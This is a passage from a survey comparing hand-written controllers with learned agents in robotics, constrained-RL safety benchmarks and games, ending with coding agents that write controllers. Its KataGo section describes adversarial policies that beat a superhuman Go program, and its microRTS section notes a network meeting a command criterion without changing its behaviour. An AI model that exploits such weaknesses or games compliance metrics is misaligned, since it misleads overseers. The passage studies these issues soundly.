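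Raffin and colleagues deliberately trained SAC without the measures normally used to prepare it for a real robot, such as varying the simulated robot during training or penalizing jerky commands. This SAC agent is therefore a weak learned baseline. The result is good evidence that training in an unmodified simulator can fail badly, but it gives little reason to think that a carefully trained network would walk more slowly than the oscillators.

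### Rough ground

A fixed rhythm is a poor choice on rough ground. If a foot slips or lands early, the oscillators continue as before, and they cannot help the robot recover from a fall. Raffin and colleagues consider feedback essential in such conditions and suggest RL as a way to add it. They say that guiding a four-legged robot outdoors, which the learned controller Miki and colleagues presented in 2022 does, is a much harder problem than the simulated tasks. Song and colleagues count walking on difficult terrain among RL's most impressive results.

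The fair classical baseline there would be a model-based controller that senses the ground, replans its steps and is tuned for the same terrain, but neither paper tests one. The oscillators' scores on flat simulated ground are no substitute for that comparison, and success outdoors does not show how much better learned controllers are than classical ones.

### The BARN Challenge

Public contests address one source of weak baselines, because each team tunes its own entry and wants to win. In the Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge, held at a large annual robotics conference, all teams use the same type of small wheeled robot. It must reach a goal through tightly packed obstacles as quickly as possible without touching anything. Teams first compete in simulation, and the organisers invite the best to race on physical obstacle courses.

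The organisers publish an account of each contest under the title *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*. In the 2022 account, they concluded that the task was far from solved, although it looks simple even to experienced roboticists. The 2023 account reports progress towards systems that work in many environments without adjustment, but many teams still struggled with dense clutter and higher speeds. By the 2024 account, teams had adopted new machine learning methods and begun to settle on a few common practices.

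| Contest | Teams in simulation | Teams invited to the physical round |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 2022 | 5 | 3 |
| London, 2023 | 10 | 6 |
| Yokohama, 2024 | 6 | 4 |

The growing use of machine learning suggests that competitors expect it to help, but doesn't show how much it does. With three to six finalists a year, the result depends heavily on which groups enter and can afford to travel. The organisers noted that participation had become more regional. A team's skill, the hours it spent and its choice of method all affect its rank, and these effects can't be separated in a contest this small. Results would be more informative if each team entered both its best script and its best learned controller.

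### When the model is wrong

High speed alone does not give learning an advantage, since the tunnel controller flew about as fast as the RL agent. Errors in the drone model matter more at high speed. RL can handle them by training on many variations of the drone, while a classical controller needs an accurate model or enough room to tolerate the error. The tunnel provided that room at the gates.

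An accurate physical model is hard to build. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) says that air forces in complex manoeuvres are particularly hard to model, and that the heavy computation limits how far ahead a classical controller can plan. Walking on loose or uneven ground is probably even harder to model, because the robot often can't tell how a surface will respond until it steps on it. This difficulty is a plausible reason why learning succeeds outdoors, though the racing experiments do not test it.

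*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) combines a model of the drone with training. A trained network sets MPC's cost function from moment to moment, and MPC uses the model to choose the commands. This hybrid raced as well as plain RL, at up to 21 metres per second, and succeeded more often than a plain network when the researchers changed the drone's mass, inertia or rotation limits. Safety filters in constrained reinforcement learning also place a model-based step after a network, but use it to correct unsafe actions.

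Lap times may not reveal how a learned controller depends on its simulator. Song and colleagues measured their real drone's control delay and included it in training, and their agent then flew the real drone without further adjustment. For the Abu Dhabi race, Bahnam and colleagues varied the simulated drone's properties by up to about 50%. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from its camera.

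## Benchmarks for reinforcement learning with safety constraints

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping harm below a set limit. Researchers use several benchmark suites to compare training methods on this task. Four of the best-known suites include no hand-written controller as a baseline. Three of the four also omit a simple learned baseline, a plain RL agent with a fixed penalty for harm.

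### A limit on average harm

At each time step t the agent earns a reward r_t and incurs a cost c_t. Training looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where 𝔼 is the average over many runs and d is the limit. In Safety Gym, the suite that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, a run lasts 1,000 steps and d is 25 unsafe steps, so an agent may be unsafe 2.5% of the time. The limit applies only to the average. An agent with nine harmless runs and 240 unsafe steps in the tenth has an average cost of 24 and counts as safe.

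The usual way to enforce the limit is the *Lagrangian method*, which puts a price λ on each unit of cost:

$$\max_\pi \ \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

J_r is the average reward per run and J_c the average cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$$

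Suppose the step size η is 0.01, the limit is 25 and λ starts at zero.

1. The agent ignores harm at first and has an average cost of 65. That is 40 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.40.
2. Each unsafe step now takes 0.40 off the agent's reward. The cost falls to 45, and λ rises by another 0.20 to 0.60.
3. The cost falls to 30, and λ rises by 0.05 to 0.65.

The penalty weight λ keeps rising until the cost falls to 25, and by then λ may be too high. If the agent becomes so cautious that its cost drops to 15, λ falls by 0.10 and the agent takes more risks again. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed such swings in training, which were smaller with a variant that also accounts for how fast the cost is changing.

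A fixed penalty is simpler because the researcher sets λ only once, but the researcher has to guess its value. Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed value does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is still learning. A Lagrangian agent whose λ starts at zero has the same problem.

### Which methods the suites compare

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: a simple one that turns and moves forward or backward, a wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Their tasks are to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The layout changes with every run, so a memorised list of moves doesn't work.

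Safety-Gymnasium adds more robots, and tasks with a speed limit. GUARD (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds drones, robot arms and hazards that chase the robot, and sets the cost limit to zero. HASARD (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses the video game Doom, where the agent sees only the screen. CRAX (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs on graphics cards and trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable suites.

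The table lists each suite's main comparison. TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, also limits how far each update can change the policy.

| Suite | Methods compared | Hand-written controller? | Plain agent with a fixed penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | PPO, TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, CPO | No | No |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | PPO and eight constrained methods | No | No |
| GUARD (2023) | TRPO and seven constrained methods | No | No |
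| HASARD (2025) | PPO, PPO with a fixed penalty, four constrained methods | No | Yes, with an arbitrary weight |
| CRAX (2026) | PPO, PPO with a fixed penalty, six constrained methods | No | Yes, after a search over settings |

Papers that propose new methods tend to reuse these sets of baselines. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with six constrained methods and plain PPO on three benchmark suites, using implementations from a shared code library.

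### The simple method against the complex one

Safety Gym's most surprising result concerned Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Before every update, CPO works out a new penalty from an approximate model of how the update will change reward and cost. Joshua Achiam, one of Safety Gym's three authors, had introduced CPO in 2017 and reported that it did better than Lagrangian methods. Over Safety Gym's 18 tasks the result was the opposite:

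| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Compared with PPO, which ignores the limit, the Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of the excess cost and CPO removed 41%. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's smaller reduction to errors in its approximations. They also left out a learned failure predictor used in the 2017 version of CPO. They tuned every method by hand and trained only three networks per task, and they warn that none of the scores reflects a method's best performance.

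The Lagrangian methods lost most of the reward, though. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian satisfied the safety limit, but its reward was 0.00 relative to PPO's, about what a robot would have earned by standing still.

Ji and colleagues' results partly support the ranking. On their 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit 14 times, more often than any of the other seven constrained methods. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each did so 8 times, so CPO compares less poorly here than in Safety Gym. In 6 of those 14 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward. Its reward was negative when it controlled a racing car that had to push a box. A parked car should earn about zero without touching a hazard, so it would rank higher. None of the suites' main comparisons includes this trivial policy.

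Results were better on the speed-limit tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's and its reward only 45% lower. The constrained methods had similar scores on these tasks.

In GUARD, where all methods share a TRPO base, the Lagrangian family was again the safest overall, while CPO and its variant kept more of the reward. But *SteinGate* (2026) reports that PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit in tests of a newer method. The cost limit, tasks and settings all affect whether the simple method works.

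The strength of a learned baseline also depends on its implementation. Ji and colleagues ran CPO from three different libraries on a humanoid robot with a speed limit. All three versions kept within the limit, but they earned 0.71, 0.36 and 0.05 times PPO's reward. A researcher who downloaded the lowest-reward version would have a very weak learned baseline without changing any settings.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

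Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, tested a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the limit:

$$J_r(\pi) - \kappa\,\max(0,\ J_c(\pi) - d)$$

With κ = 5, an agent whose cost is 10 over the limit loses 50 points, and an agent below the limit loses nothing. A plain fixed penalty would subtract points from both for every unit of cost. Penalizing only the excess means κ doesn't have to be exact. In theory, any κ at least as large as the ideal λ gives the same best policy. In practice, a κ that was too small failed, and all sufficiently large values produced nearly identical results.

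The two test tasks were a race car with a speed limit and MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and obstacles. Feasible Actor-Critic is a Lagrangian method that uses a second network to set the multiplier λ separately for each situation. A safety layer corrects individual actions, and Recovery RL switches to a second, cautious policy when it predicts danger.

| Method | Race car: reward | Race car: cost | MetaDrive: success | MetaDrive: cost |
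|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty on the excess | 685 | 5.4 | 73% | 4.3 |
| Lagrangian | 566 | 7.3 | 74% | 9.2 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 632 | 7.8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Safety layer | 652 | 76.3 | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | 624 | 187.1 | 78% | 14.2 |

The fixed penalty had the highest reward and the lowest cost on the first task and was competitive on the second. Zhang and colleagues proposed it themselves, and two tasks with five training runs each can't establish that it is better than the Lagrangian methods. The results do show that a method with one fixed number can perform comparably to one that trains a network to set the penalty.

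HASARD includes a simpler fixed-penalty agent, for which every unit of cost counts as negative reward. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy set the penalty weight to 1.0 for all tasks and say this choice was arbitrary. The agent still earned the highest reward of any method within the cost limit on two of the 18 combinations of task and difficulty. In one of these, which requires climbing down into a cave without getting hurt, it scored 238 with a cost of 0.7, while the best constrained method that met the limit scored 232 with a cost of 44.

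The same penalty weight worked poorly in other tasks. In a shooting task with bystanders, the fixed-penalty agent had a cost of 24, compared with 5 for the method that best kept to the limit. In a harder version of a task where the agent collects health items and avoids poison, the fixed-penalty agent learned to collect almost nothing. Its reward was 0.01, compared with over 30 for the best constrained methods.

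Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy then tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the easiest level. In the health-item task, a weight of 1 gave a cost of 6.0, slightly over the limit of about 5, and a weight of 2 stopped the agent from collecting anything. The useful values probably lie between 1 and 2, which they did not test. They conclude that manual tuning can find many trade-offs but that a fixed penalty cannot meet a given limit. A fixed penalty has no mechanism for meeting a limit within one training run, but a search over weights across several runs could aim for it. Half a dozen runs at about two hours each would take half a day per task.

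The Lagrangian method's advantage is that it does this search during a single run, but it still has its own settings to tune. Zhang and colleagues found that the step size for λ strongly affected both reward and cost, and that a large step could ruin training. A comparison with equal tuning would therefore give each method the same number of training runs to adjust its settings.

### Classical control on the same tasks

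*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the comparison between scripted baselines and learned agents that the other suites leave out. Its tasks are to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a quadrotor that moves only vertically or in a vertical plane. It runs the simulation and also supplies the equations of motion and the constraints as formulas, so both RL agents and classical controllers can use it.

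The simplest classical method is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It approximates the system with linear equations and computes the feedback gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. The suite also includes model predictive control (MPC), which is also used in drone racing and plans a short way ahead at every step. GP-MPC is a hybrid that starts from a physical model and learns a correction from data. PPO and SAC learn without a model.

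LQR, GP-MPC, PPO and SAC all balanced the pole and followed the quadrotor's path. LQR had fairly large errors on the quadrotor, whose motion a linear model describes poorly, and the two RL agents oscillated slowly around the path. GP-MPC started from a model whose parameters were 150% too high, but it still balanced the pole much like LQR, which had the correct parameters.

Before any training, GP-MPC performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated practice. It needed a tenth of their data or less to reach its best performance. With enough practice, both RL agents matched GP-MPC on the cart, and PPO also matched it on the quadrotor.

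On the cart, plain PPO learned to violate the constraints less often but never matched GP-MPC. On the quadrotor, Yuan and colleagues set a path that ran outside the permitted area, so no controller could follow it fully without violating the constraints. GP-MPC followed the path less accurately to stay inside the area. A linear MPC with the wrong model violated the constraints more than GP-MPC did.

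The model-based controllers also coped better when the pole's length changed, though they had no such advantage against noise in the commands.

These results favour controllers that have a model, even a poor one, but they are weak evidence for scripted controllers in general. Yuan and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the suite and say that optimal tuning was beyond their scope. The controllers did not all optimise the same objective, and only some of them knew the physics. Cart-poles and simplified quadrotors also have short, well-known equations, so classical control should be strongest on them. The 1,000 seconds of practice, under 17 minutes, is easy to run in a simulator but could mean many crashes on a real drone.

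### Safety filters

A *safety filter* sits between a learned agent and the robot. It passes on every action that it predicts to be safe and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest action that keeps within the constraint. The version that Zhang and colleagues call a safety layer solves

$$\min_a \ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|a - a_{agent}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^\top a + c \le \epsilon$$

where a_agent is the agent's proposal, g describes how the action affects the constrained quantity, c is the current value of that quantity and ε is its limit.

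Suppose a car travels at 1.4 m/s, the limit is 1.5 m/s and the filter acts every tenth of a second. With acceleration a, the next speed is 1.4 + 0.1a, so the largest safe acceleration is 1 m/s². If the agent chooses 3 m/s², the filter reduces it to 1 m/s², but it leaves a choice of 0.5 m/s² unchanged.

People design the form of this rule, but g can come from a physical model or from training. A filter that looks only one step ahead can react too late, such as when a car is already so close to a wall that no safe action is left. More careful filters check that a safe sequence of actions will still exist several steps later, or limit how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe region.

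In Yuan and colleagues' cart test, PPO with a learned safety layer had about as few violations as GP-MPC but needed far more training examples. A filter based on a physical model with learned corrections had similarly few violations with much less data. On a quadrotor path that could not be followed exactly without violating the constraints, PPO with the safety layer had difficulty balancing path-following against staying within them.

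The learned layer did worse on other tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' race car task, the agent with the layer had a cost of 76, ten times that of the Lagrangian agent. They attribute this to the layer's linear approximation and to its looking only a short way ahead. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that the layer kept a drone and a three-joint arm safe but failed on a four-legged robot, whose movements are much less linear. Neither comparison tested filters built on an accurate model, so these results are not evidence against such filters.

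### The case for leaving scripts out

Suites have good reasons to compare only learned agents. Zhao, Sun and colleagues restrict GUARD to methods that have no model of the robot, because such methods rest on fewer assumptions. Ray and colleagues measure how much harm an agent causes while it learns by averaging the cost over all of training. A finished script does not learn, so it has no comparable figure. A script that read the exact position of every obstacle from the simulator would also be using privileged information, so its score would not measure the same thing as a learned agent's.

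This last argument is weaker for Safety Gym than it looks, because its agents don't receive raw sensor data either. By default, the simulator converts the true positions of nearby objects into clean distance readings, with a separate set for each kind of object. A script could use these readings to turn towards the goal and steer around the nearest hazard. Ray and colleagues describe their simplest robot as particularly easy to control for navigation, so such a script might do well there. The case for leaving scripts out is much stronger for Doggo, which would need a walking gait first, and for Doom, where an agent would have to recognise objects on the screen.

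None of these reasons applies to a fixed penalty. An agent trained with one learns from the same observations, needs no model and can use the same training code.

A suite of this kind can support the claim that one training method keeps average cost within a limit more reliably than another, or earns more reward while doing so. GUARD is well suited to such comparisons because its methods share a base algorithm and network size. To claim that a complicated method justifies its added complexity, a researcher also needs to compare it with a fixed penalty whose weight has been properly searched, and CRAX's speed makes that search much faster. To claim that the task requires learning, or that the agent is safer than a program an engineer would write, the researcher needs to test a script with the same sensor readings. Otherwise, a few lines of code might have done as well, even if the agent's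 score is perfect.

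## Games

In a game, scripts and learned agents play by the same rules, and researchers can easily repeat a match thousands of times. But most games measure only winning, which is indirect evidence about safety. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four language-model agents that defeated the game's final dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes each, but the run still succeeded because Minecraft revives dead players.

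Games tell us more about safety when a single death ends the run, or when the opponent is looking for a weakness.

### The NetHack Challenge

NetHack is a text-based game from 1987. The player has to descend through about 50 dungeon levels, take an amulet and carry it back out. Death is permanent. Each game generates a new dungeon, so an agent can't win with a memorised list of moves, which was possible in the StarCraft benchmark SMAC.

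In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a NetHack contest for both scripts and learned agents. According to *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers ranked entries by games won, then by median score and then by mean score. In the final round, each submission played 4,096 games with different characters, from strong fighters such as the Valkyrie to weak ones such as the Tourist. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

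Scripts took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. That entry, RAPH, was a hybrid in which hand-written rules chose between skills such as eating and exploring, and a trained network did the fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that the scripts scored more than four times as high as neural agents, presumably because it leaves out the hybrid.

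Lack of effort by the neural teams doesn't explain the result. The organisers gave them working code to start from, while the script teams wrote everything from scratch, often many thousands of lines. One neural team, Kakao Brain, trained separate agents for five of the harder characters, each for 10 billion steps on a cluster with 16 graphics cards.

Even so, 5,300 is only just above a beginner's score. A winning game scores at least 12,200, and winning human games average about 7 million. The scoring also encouraged some agents to stay on the first level, where the monsters are less dangerous. This was a sensible way to protect a weak character's score, but agents that stayed there had no chance of winning, and they ran out of food and often starved.

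### Why a long game favoured scripts

AutoAscend is a set of strategies that can interrupt one another. It explores until it sees a monster, then fights, and stops fighting if it needs emergency healing. In combat it scores 34 possible actions with a hand-written formula and takes the best. Its rules for food are just as explicit:

- Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
- When hungry and without a corpse, eat rations from the bag.
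- When about to faint, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

Someone who knows the game can write these rules down quickly, but a reinforcement learning agent has to discover them from deaths that may come thousands of steps after the mistake. A full game can take more than 50,000 steps, and reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9999, a reward 50,000 steps away is worth about 0.7% of its full value (0.9999^50,000). With γ = 0.999, it is worth practically nothing.

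Exploring at random is slow too. Throwing a dagger usually takes three keystrokes, for the throw, the item and the direction. The contest allowed 113 actions at each step, so a random agent has about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of making a particular throw. Hambro and colleagues report that one of the neural baselines often got stuck in the game's menus.

Scripts could also use what players already knew about the game, while there was no clear way to give a network the advice in the NetHack Wiki. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), AutoAscend stays on the first level until its character reaches experience level 8 and then descends quickly. This simple plan takes thousands of steps to carry out.

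### NetHack since 2021

Piterbarg and colleagues recorded AutoAscend's games and trained networks to imitate them. Their best agent beat the median score of earlier fully neural agents by 127% when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when agents could also learn by playing. They concluded that scaling up alone would not close the gap with the best scripts. In late 2024, *Syllabus* still ranked RL agents that learn by playing behind both hand-written bots and networks that imitate recorded games.

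Language models have since made much faster progress, probably in part because they have read about the game. The usual measure comes from *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of language models on games. An agent's score is based on the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level it reaches, and is the share of human games that went on to win from there. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best game on BALROG's public leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.6%. It gave GPT-5.6 a searchable log of everything the model had seen and done, and the model's best first game scored 25.7%. When the model played the same dungeon five times and kept its log, its best game scored 40.8%.

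GPT-6 Astra won a full game of NetHack on September 21, 2026. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes this as the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The model played a Valkyrie, could consult the game's source code, and won on its third attempt after 37,140 turns. It also wrote its own interface to the game, including helper programs for the tedious parts.

Scripted bots had won NetHack before, but only in older versions. *LuckyMera* (2023) explains that BotHack, the first to win, relied mostly on an exploit that no longer works. A second bot, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, and the developers soon fixed that flaw too.

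The software-testing company Antithesis has the most reliable result. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the company's search system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of the game's random seeds. This is easier than winning with one life, because the search can try many continuations and keep the one that works.

| System | Type | Result | Conditions |
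|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend, 2021 | Script | Median score 5,300, no wins | 4,096 games per submission, rotating characters |
| GPT-5.6 with a log, 2026 | Language model | Best game 40.8% on BALROG's scale | Five games in the same dungeon |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Language model with its own helper code | One win in three attempts | Valkyrie, source code available |
| Antithesis, 2026 | Search | Winning path on nearly 80% of seeds | Search over many continuations |

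Learned agents have overtaken scripted ones in their best single game, since GPT-6 Astra has won and AutoAscend never came close. Which does better in typical games is less certain, because one win with an easy character is weak evidence of the median result over thousands of games with every character. A script like AutoAscend also has the advantage of costing almost nothing to run.

Hand-written code still helps language models a good deal. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on NetHack with and without 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range. The skills raised average progress on BALROG's scale from 0.69% to 1.98% and cut the cost of a game from $4.35 to $0.59. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games with the skills and in 3% without. The model picks the strategy and the scripted skills carry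 it out, which is the reverse of RAPH's design.

### microRTS

microRTS is a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, build barracks and train units to destroy each other. It has a yearly contest, which scripted and search-based entries used to win. The developers of one rival bot complained in *microPhantom* (2020) that contests can reward hard-coded bots tailored to win them over new AI techniques. For a comparison of methods, such tailoring is welcome, because it is the tuning that many published baselines lack.

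*Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes an early RL agent that won 91% of its games against a pool of other bots. It took 63 hours to train and played on only one map, a 16-by-16 grid. Two years later, RAISocketAI, a deep RL agent by Goodfriend, won the μRTS competition.

*Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024) tested RAISocketAI on six maps against two earlier winners, the scripts COAC and Mayari. RAISocketAI won every game against both. It won far fewer against LISS, a method that generates scripts automatically by searching for good programs: 59% on one map, 12% on another, 2.5% on a third and none on the other three.

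Because LISS came later, its developers could test it against RAISocketAI, whereas RAISocketAI could not have trained against LISS. RAISocketAI had the same advantage over the two older scripts. A fairer test would let each side prepare for the other, as teams do between yearly contests.

RL agents for microRTS can still fail badly against opponents they didn't train against. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained a plain PPO agent and tested it on a map from its training. It won 55% and 1% of its games against the two strongest opponents it had not trained against. They then used the same training budget for a second system, which chooses among 192 combinations of hand-defined commands, such as "defend" or "build heavy units", based on what it has seen of the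 opponent. A network carries out the commands. This system won 97% and 34% of its games against the same two opponents.

Leenders and colleagues used the Lagrangian method from constrained RL to train the network to follow commands. By the end of training, it met the criterion for the "offense" command 79% of the time. But when they issued that command in the middle of a game, the army's position was about the same as in a matching game without it, so the network may have met the criterion mostly by playing as it would have anyway. A high rate of compliance with a safety constraint could likewise be poor evidence that the constraint changes the agent's behaviour.

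### Pokémon battles

Scripts and language models have also competed in Pokémon battles, where each player commands a team of creatures and can't see everything about the opponent's team. *PokéChamp* (2025) compared several players, including a rule-based bot called Abyssal, using Elo ratings, which summarise each player's results against all opponents. A higher rating is better.

| Player | Type | Wins against Abyssal | Elo |
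|---|---|---|---|
| PokéChamp with GPT-4o | Language model with search | 84% | 1268 |
| PokéChamp with Llama 3.1 8B | Language model with search | 56% | 1204 |
| Abyssal | Script | – | 1117 |
| One-step lookahead | Script | 44% | 1107 |
| PokéLLMon with GPT-4o | Language model | 40% | 1020 |
| Max Power | Script | 16% | 885 |
| Random moves | Trivial policy | 0% | 399 |

PokéChamp uses its language model inside a minimax search, which looks for the move with the best result if the opponent replies as well as it can. A small model with this search outranks the much larger GPT-4o without it, so the search seems to matter more than the model. PokéChamp also won 90% of its games against Abyssal when both sides had the same team, so its lead doesn't come from having better creatures.

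A researcher's conclusion about PokéLLMon would depend on which scripted baseline it was compared with. By the standard Elo formula, it should beat Max Power in about 68% of games, yet it loses to Abyssal in more than half. The PokéChamp developers ran this test themselves, whereas in an open contest someone could have improved Abyssal as well.

### The encircling attack on Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. It combines a trained network with a search that examines possible continuations before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an RL agent that was trained only to beat KataGo and won more than 97% of their games.

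The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The attack can succeed even when KataGo's search is increased to 10 million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

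KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by training new attackers:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |

Both new attackers used variations of the same ring. The repairs helped, since the win rates are well below the original 97% and the second attacker faced a much deeper search. But a program is not secure if it loses more than half its games to a strategy its developers already know about. The same researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

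### Why a high average isn't a guarantee

Suppose an agent meets opponent i in a share p_i of its games and wins a share w_i of those. Its average win rate is the sum of p_i × w_i over all opponents. Losses to one opponent can't exceed total losses, so

$$w_i \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-\bar w}{p_i}$$

where w̄ is the average. If an agent wins 97% of its games overall, it must win at least 70% against an opponent that it meets in a tenth of them. Against an opponent that it meets in 3% of games or fewer, it could lose every time. For an opponent that was never in the test, the average gives no bound at all. Playing more games makes the average more precise but doesn't change this.

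The agent with the 91% win rate in *Gym-μRTS* had a weakness of this kind. It struggled most against Droplet, a bot that attacks early with its workers and usually destroyed the agent's first barracks. The agent had rarely encountered this, so it kept trying to build another barracks until it ran out of resources.

How much a rare failure matters for safety depends on whether someone is trying to cause it. Drivers in ordinary traffic do not search for a car's weaknesses, so a failure that needs a one-in-a-billion coincidence adds little to the risk, and an average over realistic traffic is a reasonable measure. Someone who wants to make the car crash would repeat the situation that works, so the worst case is the right measure for that threat. The mix of situations can also change without an attacker, as it did when Distelzweig and colleagues moved their self-play driving networks from traffic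 made up of copies of themselves to IDM traffic.

Scripts have such weaknesses too. COAC and Mayari had both won the microRTS contest, but RAISocketAI beat them in every game on those six maps.

A short script has the advantage that an engineer can often find its weakness by reading it. Anyone who reads the NeuroNCAP braking rule can see before testing it that it has no code for steering. KataGo's developers knew which attack they had to stop but had no line of code they could change to stop it. This advantage shrinks as a script grows. AutoAscend's strategies can interrupt each other in so many ways that its developers built a tool to visualise and debug them.

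A fair comparison of worst cases would need to give an attacker the same training budget against a script and a learned agent of similar strength, and none of these experiments did. microRTS would suit this comparison well because programs found by search already compete with the best RL agents there, and an attacker could probably train in days.

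## Scripts written by AI coding agents

LISS, the method that beat a contest-winning RL agent at microRTS, finds its scripts by automatic search. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, can now write scripts too. A coding agent writes a controller, tests it in the simulator, reads the records of the controller's failures and revises the code.

Weng (2026) argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* that many hand-written rules were good enough but took too much work to maintain. A rule that fixes one case breaks another, and after enough patches people are afraid to delete anything. A coding agent can do this work in hours, and in one study of fluid control the work cost about $12 per task.

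*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the idea, in which a language model improved scripts for three Atari games. In Pong, the script reached the maximum of 21 points after 43 minutes, while PPO took 2 hours 24 minutes to reach 19. In Breakout, the script scored 353 and PPO scored 443. This version needed more help from people. The scripts received the exact position of every object, and the researchers supplied hints about strategy.

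### Breakout, rule by rule

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The maximum score is 864. Weng first asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a strategy that solves the game, and the result was mediocre. Weng then asked it to maintain a whole cycle of experiments:

1. Try each action and inspect what the game returns.
2. Write code that locates the ball and paddle. Codex found them by colour on the screen, then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for matching values.
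3. Write a controller, play full games and record the scores.
4. Watch the replays and find out what went wrong.
5. Change a rule, test again and remove code that turns out to be unnecessary.

The controller's main rule predicts where the ball will come down. If the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle and falls 3 pixels per step, it arrives in 20 steps. If it also moves 2 pixels to the right per step, it lands 40 pixels further right. The code also accounts for bounces off the side walls.

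The first version scored 99. These changes took it to the maximum:

| Score | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 387 | The script added a sideways offset to its aim | Remove the offset |
| 507 | The ball got stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks | After 1,024 steps without a point, aim up to 12 pixels to one side, and vary the offset every 256 steps |
| 839 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim three steps ahead of such a ball instead of six |
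| 864 | Late in the game, the loop-breaking offset pulled the paddle away from the ball | After the first wall of bricks, phase out the offset as the ball gets close, and correct for 2 pixels of paddle drift |

The last change repaired a failure that the loop-breaking rule had caused. The finished script scored 864 in each of three games. Codex then replaced the memory readings with screen images, and this version reached 864 after another 14,504 steps. The 14,504 steps exclude those Codex had already used to work out the rules.

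Weng calls the process *heuristic learning*: the agent improves a program from feedback, and no neural network's weights change.

### Walking robots and 57 Atari games

Weng also had Codex write controllers for two simulated walking robots. For the four-legged Ant, Codex started with a rhythmic gait that scored about 2,290, then raised the score to about 3,160 with steering feedback and a more complex rhythm. Codex then added planning. At every step, the script tries dozens of small corrections to the gait in a copy of the simulator's physics model and carries out the start of the best one. The average over five runs rose to 6,005. A script for the two-legged HalfCheetah also plans ahead and averaged 11,837.

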